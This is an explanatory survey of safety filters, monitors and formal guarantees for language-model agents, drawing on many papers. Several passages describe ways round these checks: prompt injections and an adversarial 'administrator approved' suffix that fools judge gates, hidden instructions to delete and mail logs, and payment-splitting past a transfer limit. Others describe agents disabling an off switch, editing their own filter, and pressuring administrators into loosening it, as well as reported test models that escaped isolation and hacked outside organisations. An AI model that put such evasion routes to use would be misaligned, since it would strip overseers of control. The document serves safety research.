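Some information-flow rules can be enforced by running several copies of a program. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes *secure multi-execution*, which runs the copies at different security levels and substitutes default values for inputs that a copy is not cleared to read. In the office, a copy of the agent that has never seen the limit would write all the emails to the seller, so the emails could not reveal the limit, but the copy also could not negotiate up to it. The company could instead enforce a cruder safety property that forbids an agent from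 emailing outsiders once it has opened the file with the limit, but this would also block many harmless emails.

The recommendation influenced by a commission has the same structure, because the rule is that the advice must not depend on who pays. The company can test for this before deployment by asking copies of the agent the same question with and without the commission. A filter that has access only to the live conversation cannot make that comparison.

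### Learning the failure set from people

If nobody can write down the failure set, a program might learn it from people, for example from demonstrations such as records of employees doing the agent's job. Demonstrations show what people did, but not why they didn't do something else. If no employee has ever paid a supplier in cash, the reason could be that the company forbids it or that no supplier has asked for it.

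In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) say it is unclear how well demonstrations or human feedback can teach an agent a general rule for avoiding side effects. They expect this to depend on how varied the training situations are and how well the agent generalises from them, both of which are difficult to measure.

The revised version of their paper also discusses a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that learns what people want from the starting state of the world. It assumes that people have already arranged things as they like, so an intact vase in a busy room is evidence that they want it that way. Krakovna and colleagues expect such an agent to interfere with changes it should leave alone. In the office, it might restore an old price list that a colleague had just updated.

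An agent can also learn a penalty for side effects from feedback. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes one such method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which prioritizes the assigned task and reduces side effects only as far as it can without exceeding a set loss in task performance. The 2026 paper instead puts the limit on harm first. A safety filter needs this order because no task justifies entering the failure set.

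Labels work when labellers can recognise the harm. Anyone can see spilled sweets in the images Nakamura and colleagues used to train their filter. But a labeller who reads that a supplier has never missed a delivery will probably mark the answer as honest even if it is false.

The most flexible option is to state the rule in ordinary language and let a language model judge each action. One of Ray's example rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A gate can check the list exactly, but it needs a judge to recognise personal data, and the enforcement theorem assumes the judge's answer is correct.

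### The trade-off between missed harms and blocked work

A judge gives each action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that, in a single decision, the available information sets a minimum false-alarm rate for each miss rate, and that combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it.

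Ray tested 23 judges on short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. Of the 132 instructions, 97 were legitimate tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the examples in half, used one half to set the threshold at which each gate blocks an instruction by conformal calibration, and tested the gate on the other half. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, every gate blocked everything. This would have happened with any judge, because a conformal bound of 5% needs at least 19 attackers' goals for calibration and each half had only 17 or 18. With a permitted rate of 10%, a gate using the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

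Longer tasks need more labels because the risk of a miss accumulates with each step. One of Ray's certificates therefore divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. To keep the total at 5% over 20 steps, the gate may miss only 0.25% of violations per step, and certifying that rate takes at least 399 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division but requires labels for whole tasks.

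Ray also ran an agent with live gates for 949 episodes under each condition, with language models of 7 billion and 3 billion parameters as judges.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented more attacks because it blocked most of the agent's actions. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

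Gates also caused some attacks to succeed. In a separate rerun of 389 paired tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate, and 22 succeeded only with it. After a block, an agent may give up or try something worse, so logs from an agent without a gate cannot show how well a gate will work. Robust barrier filters had the same problem when they changed their own data.

An instruction's context can matter more than its wording. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls. In one, the instruction came from the user. In the other, the unauthorised version, it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. Counting ties as half, the larger judge scored the unauthorised version higher in 97% of pairs and the smaller judge in 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

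Attackers can also write text to mislead the judge. Ray added a suffix of 16 tokens (words or word fragments) claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. A threshold calibrated on ordinary violations therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who knows about the judge.

### Measuring side effects without listing harms

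Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by discouraging agents from changing their surroundings more than necessary. A hard rule against irreversible changes would protect a vase in a robot's path, but it would also prevent the robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's reward r:

r − β d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to other states:

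d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all N states y. In the simplest version, without randomness, R(s; y) is 1 if the agent can reach y from s and 0 otherwise. An action that cuts the agent off from 40 of 100 states therefore has a d of 0.4.

*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It penalises the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could achieve each of a set of other goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that this made agents cautious but still effective in small grid worlds, even when the other goals were random.

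The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. In one grid that Krakovna and colleagues tested, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using either measure took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step prevented both behaviours.

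These experiments relied on a perfect simulator of inaction, and computing relative reachability exactly requires a calculation for every pair of states. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent judged against that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash is worse.

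*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, in which ordinary trained agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects. Its levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is encouraging because nobody had specified what to protect, but a safety filter needs to prevent all such side effects.

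In the office, relative reachability would register a leak of customers' addresses to a fraudster, because nobody can make the fraudster forget them. But a thank-you note can't be undone either, and the measure weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by their value to people and learning the weights from feedback, which brings back the problems of labels. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* adds that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A misleading answer may harm the manager without reducing what the agent can do.

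Side-effect measures are more promising for preventing a loss of control. Administrator rights make an agent better able to achieve almost any goal, and attainable utility preservation penalises that gain in ability. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch. When side effects were measured against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for losing ability disabled the switch, while those also penalised for gaining ability left it alone. They warn that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

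*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts later updates. Its theorem concerns the goal, and a filter between an agent and its tools cannot check which goal the agent has. A penalty during training does not guarantee a particular goal either. Turner has since called it a misconception to think of rewards as incentives, because rewards shape what a network learns. If he is right, an agent trained with a side-effect penalty may not care about side effects.

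A more recent method puts the penalty into the choice of each action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the goals of attainable utility preservation with scores from a group of overseers, such as small language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action. After each step, a controller adjusts the penalty's weight λ:

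λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harm raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless step lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless steps cancel one harm. A high enough λ always forces the default action. The long-run rate of harm therefore cannot exceed 5%, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

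The controller was tested on a coding agent with secret instructions to insert security flaws in about half of its tasks. Without oversight, the agent solved about three tasks in ten and delivered flawed code in more than half. The safe default solved about one in eight without any flaws. The controller kept the flaw rate close to each target, but under strict targets the agent solved only slightly more tasks than the default.

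The controller needs feedback after each step on whether harm occurred, so someone still has to define harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### One context at a time

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification only has to define which parts of the state space are off limits in a particular context, not capture everything people value. A separate specification would cover what the system should achieve. The post adds that AI tools could look for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising consequences of it, and that outsiders can inspect a written specification. It also suggests checking only that a backup controller could still recover the system.

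This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers can define an overload once and apply the same definition every day. According to the post, power grids and supply chains are suitable uses, but formally specifying safety for chatbots "seems intractable" because natural language is such an open domain. It proposes building many narrow applications in the hope of covering a wide range of uses.

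The office agent's context changes with every task. Deleting old drafts is sensible when the agent is chasing invoices, but it may destroy evidence when the agent is preparing for an audit. In another task, the agent is allowed to quote a supplier's emails to that supplier but not to a competitor. Each task needs its own failure set, which someone has to supply before the agent starts.

The company could write a failure set for each type of task in advance, but an open-ended agent also accepts tasks that nobody listed. The company could instead apply every prohibition all the time, but then rules meant for audits would stop the agent from deleting drafts on Monday, and each new type of task would leave it less freedom. A language model could write a specification for each task as it arrives, but the proof would then show only that the agent meets that specification, including any mistakes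 in it. Policy languages help people write such rules. Progent, a 2025 guard described in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, grants each tool call the least privilege it needs, but someone still has to decide which privileges those are.

The effects of one task also last into the next. If the agent deletes a draft on Monday, as Monday's rules allow, the draft is still missing on Tuesday, when an audit requires it. Monday's failure set would have to account for the audit, and nobody can do that for a task that does not exist yet.

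Some rules make sense in every context. The agent should never exceed a spending limit, delete the backups or change its own permissions, and a gate can enforce all three with a few counters and a list of forbidden commands. For a task without its own specification, the company could let the agent read files and write drafts but not send or delete anything. This would prevent overspending and permanent deletions even in tasks nobody foresaw. But an employee would have to check and send every email the agent drafted for such a task, and she could still miss a misleading sentence.

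## What has been guaranteed for language-model agents?

Two groups have built and tested control-theoretic safety filters for language-model agents. Pandya and colleagues (IASEAI 2026) trained a filter on the text that an agent reads and writes. It prevented many failures in simulation, but nobody has proved a guarantee for it. Baheri and Wei proved a bound on the risk of harm for agents whose situation an engineer can summarise in a few yes-or-no facts.

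### Learning a safety value from text

A shopping agent receives only text, such as the contents of a web page and a record of its past actions. ReGuard, the filter that Pandya and colleagues trained, uses a language model's internal encoding of this text as the state z. An action a is the text the agent outputs. The margin l still measures something in the world, such as the money left in the user's budget.

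ReGuard estimates a number Q(z, a) for each action, the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes the action and then does its best to avoid failure. The training equation is the one that Nakamura and colleagues used for robot images, with the action as an added input:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) l(s₊) + γ min { l(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊) }

where s₊ and z₊ are the state of the world and the encoded text after the action, and a₊ is the action after that. Suppose a steering command leaves a car 6 metres from an obstacle, and the best later steering brings it no closer than 2 metres. With γ at 0.99, the command gets a Q of 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.04. If even the best later steering ends 1 metre inside the obstacle, Q is −0.93. The filter lets an action through if its Q is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. One network therefore serves as both monitor and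 fallback.

ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. It writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score, which Pandya and colleagues reinterpret as a value of Q. The world changes only when the agent finishes its message, so the margin stays the same until then. Training for safety alone could teach the model to write gibberish, because the equation doesn't reward good English. The training program therefore considers only the most likely tokens, which together carry 90% of the original model's probability.

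### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first experiment, a language model steers a simulated car. Pandya and colleagues do not recommend this for real cars, but chose driving because the car's true state consists of only three numbers, so they could train a nearly ideal filter on it for comparison. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position and heading and of two obstacles, then answers with the letter for left, straight or right. The car has to reach the end of the track without hitting anything or leaving the road.

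| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, judge knows the right answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The "one-step" drivers learned to give answers that a judge approved individually, without seeing where those answers led. This worked when the judge had the true-state filter's answers, which are available only in toy problems, but worked badly when the judge was an ordinary language model. The general-purpose models were not trained for the task and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may drive better.

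ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor than as a driver. It approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback avoided failure, but also 44% of those after which the fallback failed. Hsu and colleagues' theorem about safety filters requires the second figure to be zero, because the filter may accept an action only if the fallback still works afterwards. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake, flagging 92% of the dangerous actions but approving only 2% of the safe ones.

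Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise three other language models without retraining it. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, which they had trained on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models. Llama Guard gave the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it predicted a crash, an option that a moving car does not have. Adding a good recovery policy to Llama Guard barely helped, because a monitor that looks one step ahead often gives the alarm too late to recover. To give the alarm in time, it would have needed to learn the safe set, the states from which failure can still be avoided.

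In the shopping experiment, the agent had to bring a cart's total below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts and the small model it was built from succeeded with five, a difference that could easily be chance with so few carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, with no safety training for the task, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer a specially trained filter.

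In the third experiment, the agent could only advise a driver, who was simulated by another language model. The agent's prompt included the correct steering command, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard stepped in only at moments it judged dangerous, the failure rate with an ordinary driver fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a second driver, who followed advice only if it seemed urgent, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capitals, but the failure rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Even a perfect value function would not let the agent control a driver who may ignore its advice.

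These figures measure a learned filter's reliability but don't guarantee it. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal proof of safety, but mention that engineers could add a statistical guarantee afterwards by sampling, as Lin and Bansal do for neural value functions. Training requires a simulator that reports harm correctly, which many kinds of office work lack. Each new definition of failure also requires new training, which took 150 hours on one graphics card for the $50 budget.

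### Reducing a transcript to four facts

Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of facts that an engineer chooses. Their main example is an agent that works on a file system. Its abstraction records whether the agent

- is in the protected directory,
- has permission to write,
- has received confirmation for the change it is about to make, and
- has already issued a destructive command.

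The agent has six possible actions. It can read, change permissions, write, delete, send, or halt. Halting ends the task and hands control to a person. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 possible states, so there are 96 pairs of state and action. The filter is a list of the permitted pairs.

The agent can cause harm in two ways. It may change permissions in the protected directory before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it may delete something elsewhere and then send a message.

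The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Once the facts and the next action are known, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of what happens next. This is the *Markov assumption*.
2. Harm is permanent, so a run that has entered a harmful state stays there.
3. The agent can halt from any state where no harm has occurred, and halting is safe.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

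The second assumption is little more than bookkeeping, and the third is harmless in a sandbox, though not everywhere. The fourth holds for a file system, which deletes a file no matter who gave the command. It fails for a supplier who bargains harder with an AI system than with a person, or a fraudster who recognises a particular model. The guarantee depends most on the Markov assumption, which lets four facts replace a transcript of any length.

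The engineer must also list every state that could follow each action, but doesn't need to know the states' probabilities. The proof is invalid if the list omits a possible state, while including extra states only makes the filter more cautious.

### Building the confidence set

Suppose the logs show that reading a file led to confirmation in half of 4,000 cases. The true probability is presumably close to one half, but a guarantee needs a limit on the error. For each pair of state and action, Baheri and Wei consider all the probabilities whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

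β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ ) )

In this formula, n is the number of observations of the pair, k is the number of states that could follow, and R is the number of pairs whose outcome is random. The engineer accepts a chance δ that the true probabilities lie outside the set for at least one pair. With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. Because β covers the combined error in both outcomes' probabilities, the true probability of confirmation is within 0.032 of one half.

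The formula is standard for independent samples, but the observations in an agent's logs are not independent. The agent chose each action based on earlier results and may, for example, have stopped using a tool after it failed once, so how often a pair appears in the logs depends on how it turned out. Baheri and Wei prove that β is still valid for logs from ordinary work if n is fixed for each pair before anyone looks at the logs and exactly the first n observations are used.

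A pair with fewer than n observations in the logs gets the widest possible set, which allows any probability for each listed outcome. The filter therefore uses the worst case for that pair.

### The bound and the theorem

Let Bₖ(s) be the bound on the probability of harm within k more steps from state s. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 if the agent has halted. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other state too. Otherwise

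Bₖ(s) = max over permitted a of max over q of Σ q(s′) Bₖ₋₁(s′)

where q ranges over the confidence set for s and a, and the sum covers the states s′ that could follow. The first maximum assumes the worst controller that obeys the filter, and the second assumes the worst environment that the logs cannot rule out. A computer starts with k = 0 and works upwards, as in the grid program for the car, except that B is a risk, so high values are bad.

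The bound can be high even when no harm has been observed. Suppose an action might cause harm but caused none in 4,000 observations and left the state unchanged each time. The worst-case probabilities in the confidence set give harm a probability of half of β, or 0.032. If the agent may repeat the action ten times, the bound is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%. Getting it below 5% would take about 158,000 harmless observations.

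The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, every controller behind the filter causes harm with probability at most B_T(s₀), where T is the maximum number of steps and s₀ is the starting state. The bound holds even if a controller remembers the whole transcript, chooses at random or tries to cause harm, because the recursion uses the worst permitted action in every state. A company can therefore replace the language model without recomputing anything, as long as the environment, the tools, the permissions, the list of facts and the definition of harm stay the same.

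Even if the logs are typical, harm can occur with a probability up to the bound. There is also a probability of at most δ that the logs are unusually unrepresentative, in which case the bound may be wrong for every model the company puts behind the filter.

To find a filter, a program first permits every action, then forbids one at a time until the bound meets a chosen budget. This search always succeeds because an agent that can only halt has zero risk. The engineer can use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it, because the confidence sets do not depend on which actions the filter permits.

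Baheri and Wei first checked the theorem on a grid of 49 cells with known probabilities, where an agent had to get past a block of nine forbidden cells in at most 16 steps. With 12,000 logged runs, the bound was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. However, the filter was cautious and forbade about half of all state-action pairs, twice as many as it would have if it could have used every observation in the logs.

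### Seven controllers in a sandbox

For the file-system test, a scripted agent that never took either route to harm produced 4,000 logged runs. The filter built from these runs forbade about 4 of the 96 pairs and certified a risk of 0.00 over ten steps. A second filter treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities, so it gave unseen harms a probability of zero. It forbade nothing and also certified a risk of zero, but an adversary whose actions it filtered caused harm every time. A third filter blocked every pair with fewer than ten observations, which was safe but forbade about 77 of the 96.

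The certified bound of zero probably depends more on the engineer's list of possible outcomes than on the observed frequencies. As the example of the harmless action shows, a few thousand observations cannot bring the bound close to zero as long as a permitted action might cause harm directly. The filter reaches zero by using the list to identify and block the steps that could complete a route to harm.

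Baheri and Wei then applied the same filter to language models without refitting it. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one version that always picked its most likely reply and another that sampled at random. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a command, the model could try again, but four blocked commands in a row ended the task.

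| Controller | Harm, no filter | Harm, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The table shows results for the versions that picked the most likely reply. None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 filtered runs. Treated as a measurement, this result puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

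Qwen2.5-7B caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. The filter blocked one delete command in each attacked run and nothing else, so the model's success rate did not change. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because it tended to change permissions before requesting confirmation. When the filter blocked the change, the model then requested confirmation. The smallest model began every run with the same forbidden command and never completed the task.

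These results show that a small fixed filter can constrain models its designers did not have in mind. They provide less evidence about the assumptions, because Baheri and Wei wrote the sandbox themselves and its rules are simple enough to capture with four facts.

### When the facts leave something out

Suppose the facts for the office agent record only that a customer's invoice is overdue and that the agent has sent a reminder. The customer has a 1% chance of ending the contract if the reminder was polite and a 21% chance if it was rude. The facts are the same in both cases, so the Markov assumption is false.

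Baheri and Wei measure such a violation by η, the largest total difference between the probabilities of the next state for two transcripts with the same facts. In the example η is at least 0.4, because the probabilities of staying and of leaving each differ by 0.2. They prove that widening every confidence set by η restores the guarantee and adds at most

Tη/2

to the bound. An η of 0.01 over 100 steps can therefore add 0.5, so a certificate of 2% becomes one of 52%. Even in the sandbox, with its ten steps, an η of 0.01 could use up the entire risk budget of 5%.

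Nobody can measure η precisely enough from logs to rule this out. Baheri and Wei test whether the next state still depends on the previous state, given the present state and action. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the sandbox, the test detected the defect in four of the seven pairs with enough data. With all four facts included, it detected no violation. The largest difference it measured was 0.08, and chance alone could have produced up to 0.20, but a real difference of 0.08 could add 0.4 to the bound over ten steps. The test also misses anything that depends on earlier parts of the transcript or on pairs that the logs do not contain, so it can show that a list of facts is inadequate but not that it is complete.

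The engineer can respond to a failed test by adding facts. For the office agent, one added fact might be whether the reminder was rude. The filter would then need a judge of tone, and the theorem does not cover that judge's mistakes. If the engineer adds facts after seeing a test, the certificate also needs new logs.

### When there are too many facts

Each new fact doubles the number of states. Twenty facts give about a million states, and with 50 tools that makes more than 52 million state-action pairs. Collecting 4,000 observations of each pair would take about 210 billion tool calls.

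β rises slowly with the number of pairs, because the formula uses only the logarithm of that number. Going from 96 pairs to 52 million increases β by about 60% if n and k stay the same. The difficulty is in observing every pair enough times and narrowing down the list of possible outcomes for each. If the engineer could not rule out any of the million states as an outcome, it would take about 350 million observations of a single pair to get β back down to 0.064.

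Many of the pairs will never occur, and an action with only one possible outcome needs no data. In a narrow job, the agent might visit only a few hundred states, and the logs would soon cover them, but open-ended work keeps producing combinations that aren't in the logs. The proof remains valid for these, but the filter must treat each one as if the worst listed outcome were certain. If this limits the agent to familiar situations, it is no longer very open-ended.

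### Proofs about the software around the model

Some guarantees do not require logs because they concern only which commands the agent's software allows. This software, called the *agent framework*, carries out the commands in a language model's output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework while treating the model as an arbitrary source of commands, so the proofs do not depend on the model's training or aims.

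One example is PocketFlow, a very small framework whose interface has four types of action. The policy permits reading only inside a chosen folder, permits only tools on an approved list and limits the number of steps. An abstract machine defines the permitted behaviour, and a proof shows that every step of the real program's model matches a permitted step of that machine. By induction, no sequence of actions can produce a forbidden effect. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks the proof and generates the Python program that runs.

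This guarantee involves no probabilities or time limit, and it still holds if someone installs a more capable model. Its main condition is that every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the verified program. If the agent finds another way to reach the network, such as a flaw in the operating system, the theorem no longer applies. The guarantee also means little if the interface is too broad. If one permitted action is to run any shell command, the agent can do anything a shell command can do without violating the guarantee. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation because these depend on what a message means.

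Language models wrote the formal specifications and proofs, which removed much of the usual labour but introduced a new kind of mistake. In one test, the template for the safety rules had no field for what the agent did. A model that could see the program's code left the nearest field empty, so every run satisfied the rule about that field. The proof passed Dafny and three additional checks meant to catch worthless specifications.

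*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to check each action before the agent takes it. The agent has to describe the action in fixed fields, such as a type and an amount, and a simple program translates these into a formula. If the solver finds a contradiction between the action, the current state and a set of rules that the agent cannot change, the action does not go ahead.

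In Wu and colleagues' banking example, an agent may transfer up to 500 a day, and changing this limit requires a privilege level of at least 10. An agent with privilege level 1 might try to split a payment of 800 into eight payments of 100. The filter keeps a running total, so it allows the first five and blocks the sixth, which would exceed the limit. In small tests with five different models as the agent, the filter stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate transfer. A language model judging the same actions was right 43% to 100% of the time, depending on which model it supervised. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not measurements of security. A simple counter could enforce the daily limit equally well, so a solver is more useful when many rules interact.

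Their theorem guarantees that a system that starts in a state satisfying the rules will always satisfy them, provided that nobody can alter the rules and that the fields describe exactly what the action will do. The second condition is hard to meet, because a field can record the amount of a payment and its recipient, but not whether the invoice behind it is genuine. The proof also needs each action to have exactly one result, because the solver establishes only that some result is compatible with the rules, and an action with several possible results could still break them. For an email to a supplier, the filter would have to check whether any possible reply leads to a violation, and someone would first have to list the replies.

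### Three layers with a probability for each

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single filter can have all the information it needs at the right time. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water. One layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the home's rules before the robot moves. A second compares the surroundings with the conditions for which engineers certified the robot, and may detect that a room is closed for a medical procedure. A third prevents collisions and limits the force of the arm while the robot works.

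Each layer has a contract, which states what it assumes and what it then delivers with some probability. The probability that the whole run is safe is

p(first) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given both)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the product is 0.857. To reach 99%, the three factors would have to average about 99.7%.

The formula is a standard rule of probability and holds for any events, so the result depends on the three numbers put into it. Bensalem and colleagues base these loosely on published tests of other systems, and the numbers are slightly inconsistent. A second formula, which should also be exact, gives 0.826 for the same robot, and one they offer as a lower bound gives 0.830. Estimating the real values is an unsolved problem. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, and a single language model may serve several layers and fail in all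 of them at once. Engineers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever the model changes. Baheri and Wei avoid this by assuming the worst controller. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds a target for certification, not certificates that anyone could use today.

The table compares the five proposals on the three assumptions that the car satisfied: known dynamics, a small state and a definable failure set.

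| Proposal | Dynamics | State | Failure set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | Weakened: learned from a simulator | Weakened: a network's encoding of the text | Left to an engineer, as a margin function | Measured reliability, no proof |
| Baheri and Wei | Weakened: probabilities come from logs, but an engineer lists the possible outcomes | Left to an engineer, who picks the facts and must make them sufficient | Left to an engineer, as a set of harmful states | Proved bound on the risk within T steps, for every controller behind the filter |
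| Moon and Varshney | Kept for the framework's code; the outside world is left out | Kept: the framework's own variables | Left to an engineer, and limited to rules about actions | Proof that no forbidden effect passes through the framework |
| Wu and colleagues | Kept: each action has one known result | Left to an engineer, who picks the variables | Left to an engineer, as fixed logical rules | Proof that the rules hold, if the fields describe each action correctly |
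| Bensalem and colleagues | Kept for the robot's motion, weakened to probabilities elsewhere | Left to an engineer, separately for each layer | Left to an engineer, as three contracts | A formula whose inputs nobody can yet estimate reliably |

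## Which unstated assumptions does a capable agent strain?

A car heading for a wall cannot reprogram its safety filter, search for mistakes in the filter's equations or coordinate with a truck behind it, so its engineer can leave these possibilities out of the safety proof. An agent that writes programs and sends messages might do any of these things, so a guarantee for it needs more than known dynamics, a small state and a definable failure set.

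### Actions that bypass the filter

A filter's proof covers only actions that the engineer has modelled and that pass through the filter. Security engineers call the requirement to check every access *complete mediation*. For the car, this means nothing can reach the brakes or the engine except through the filter.

Office software offers many indirect ways to cause an effect. Suppose a company's payroll program reads a spreadsheet every night and pays everyone listed in it. A filter that keeps a running total of the agent's transfers won't count money that leaves because the agent edited the spreadsheet. The edit passes through the filter, but the filter's model classes it as a file change, not a payment.

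Baheri and Wei use a finite catalogue of tool-call types. If an argument matters for safety, such as which folder to delete, the engineer must split the type by that argument or record the difference in the state. This is manageable for folders, but a sound model of "run this program" would have to include every harm that any program could do, so the filter would probably block one of the agent's most useful calls.

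Engineers can avoid much of this by checking effects where they leave the system. A spending limit at the bank applies to a payment whether the agent ordered it directly or through payroll. Similarly, engineers can let an agent run any program on a computer, as long as the computer really is isolated.

Two disclosures show that this last condition can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models the company was testing got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model under test gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, writes that such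 test environments "should have been sealed off".

These incidents show that two leading developers were wrong about where their boundaries were. They don't refute any theorem, but if a proof assumes a boundary, its guarantee depends on that boundary holding. Chan quotes Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, who thinks safety increasingly depends on which authorities an agent holds and which of its actions need approval.

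### A filter that the agent can change

Control engineers usually leave the filter's program out of the model's state, so nothing that happens to the machine in the model can alter the filter.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents "dualistic" if they stand outside their environment in this way. Its example is Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can change his brain. The paper's embedded agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and modify herself.

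The standard theoretical agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei, the video game player in *Embedded Agency* who is separate from the game he plays. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI assumes its own policy stays fixed, whatever happens in the environment.

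An office agent's safety filter is part of the environment the agent acts on, because the filter is a program on a computer and its rules are in a file. If the agent also maintains the company's software, a routine update might replace a library that the filter uses, and the filter might then let every action through. The safety proof would still be correct for the old filter, but it wouldn't cover the changed one.

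The engineer can include in the state whether the filter is intact, and treat every state with a damaged filter as a failure. The filter must then reject any action that might damage it. This works against damage through routes the engineer knows about, such as the rule file, the library and the administrator's password.

The filter is safer on a separate computer that the agent has no credentials for, but the agent may still change the filter indirectly by influencing the people who run it. For example, if the agent blames the filter for every delay in its weekly reports, an administrator may eventually loosen the rules.

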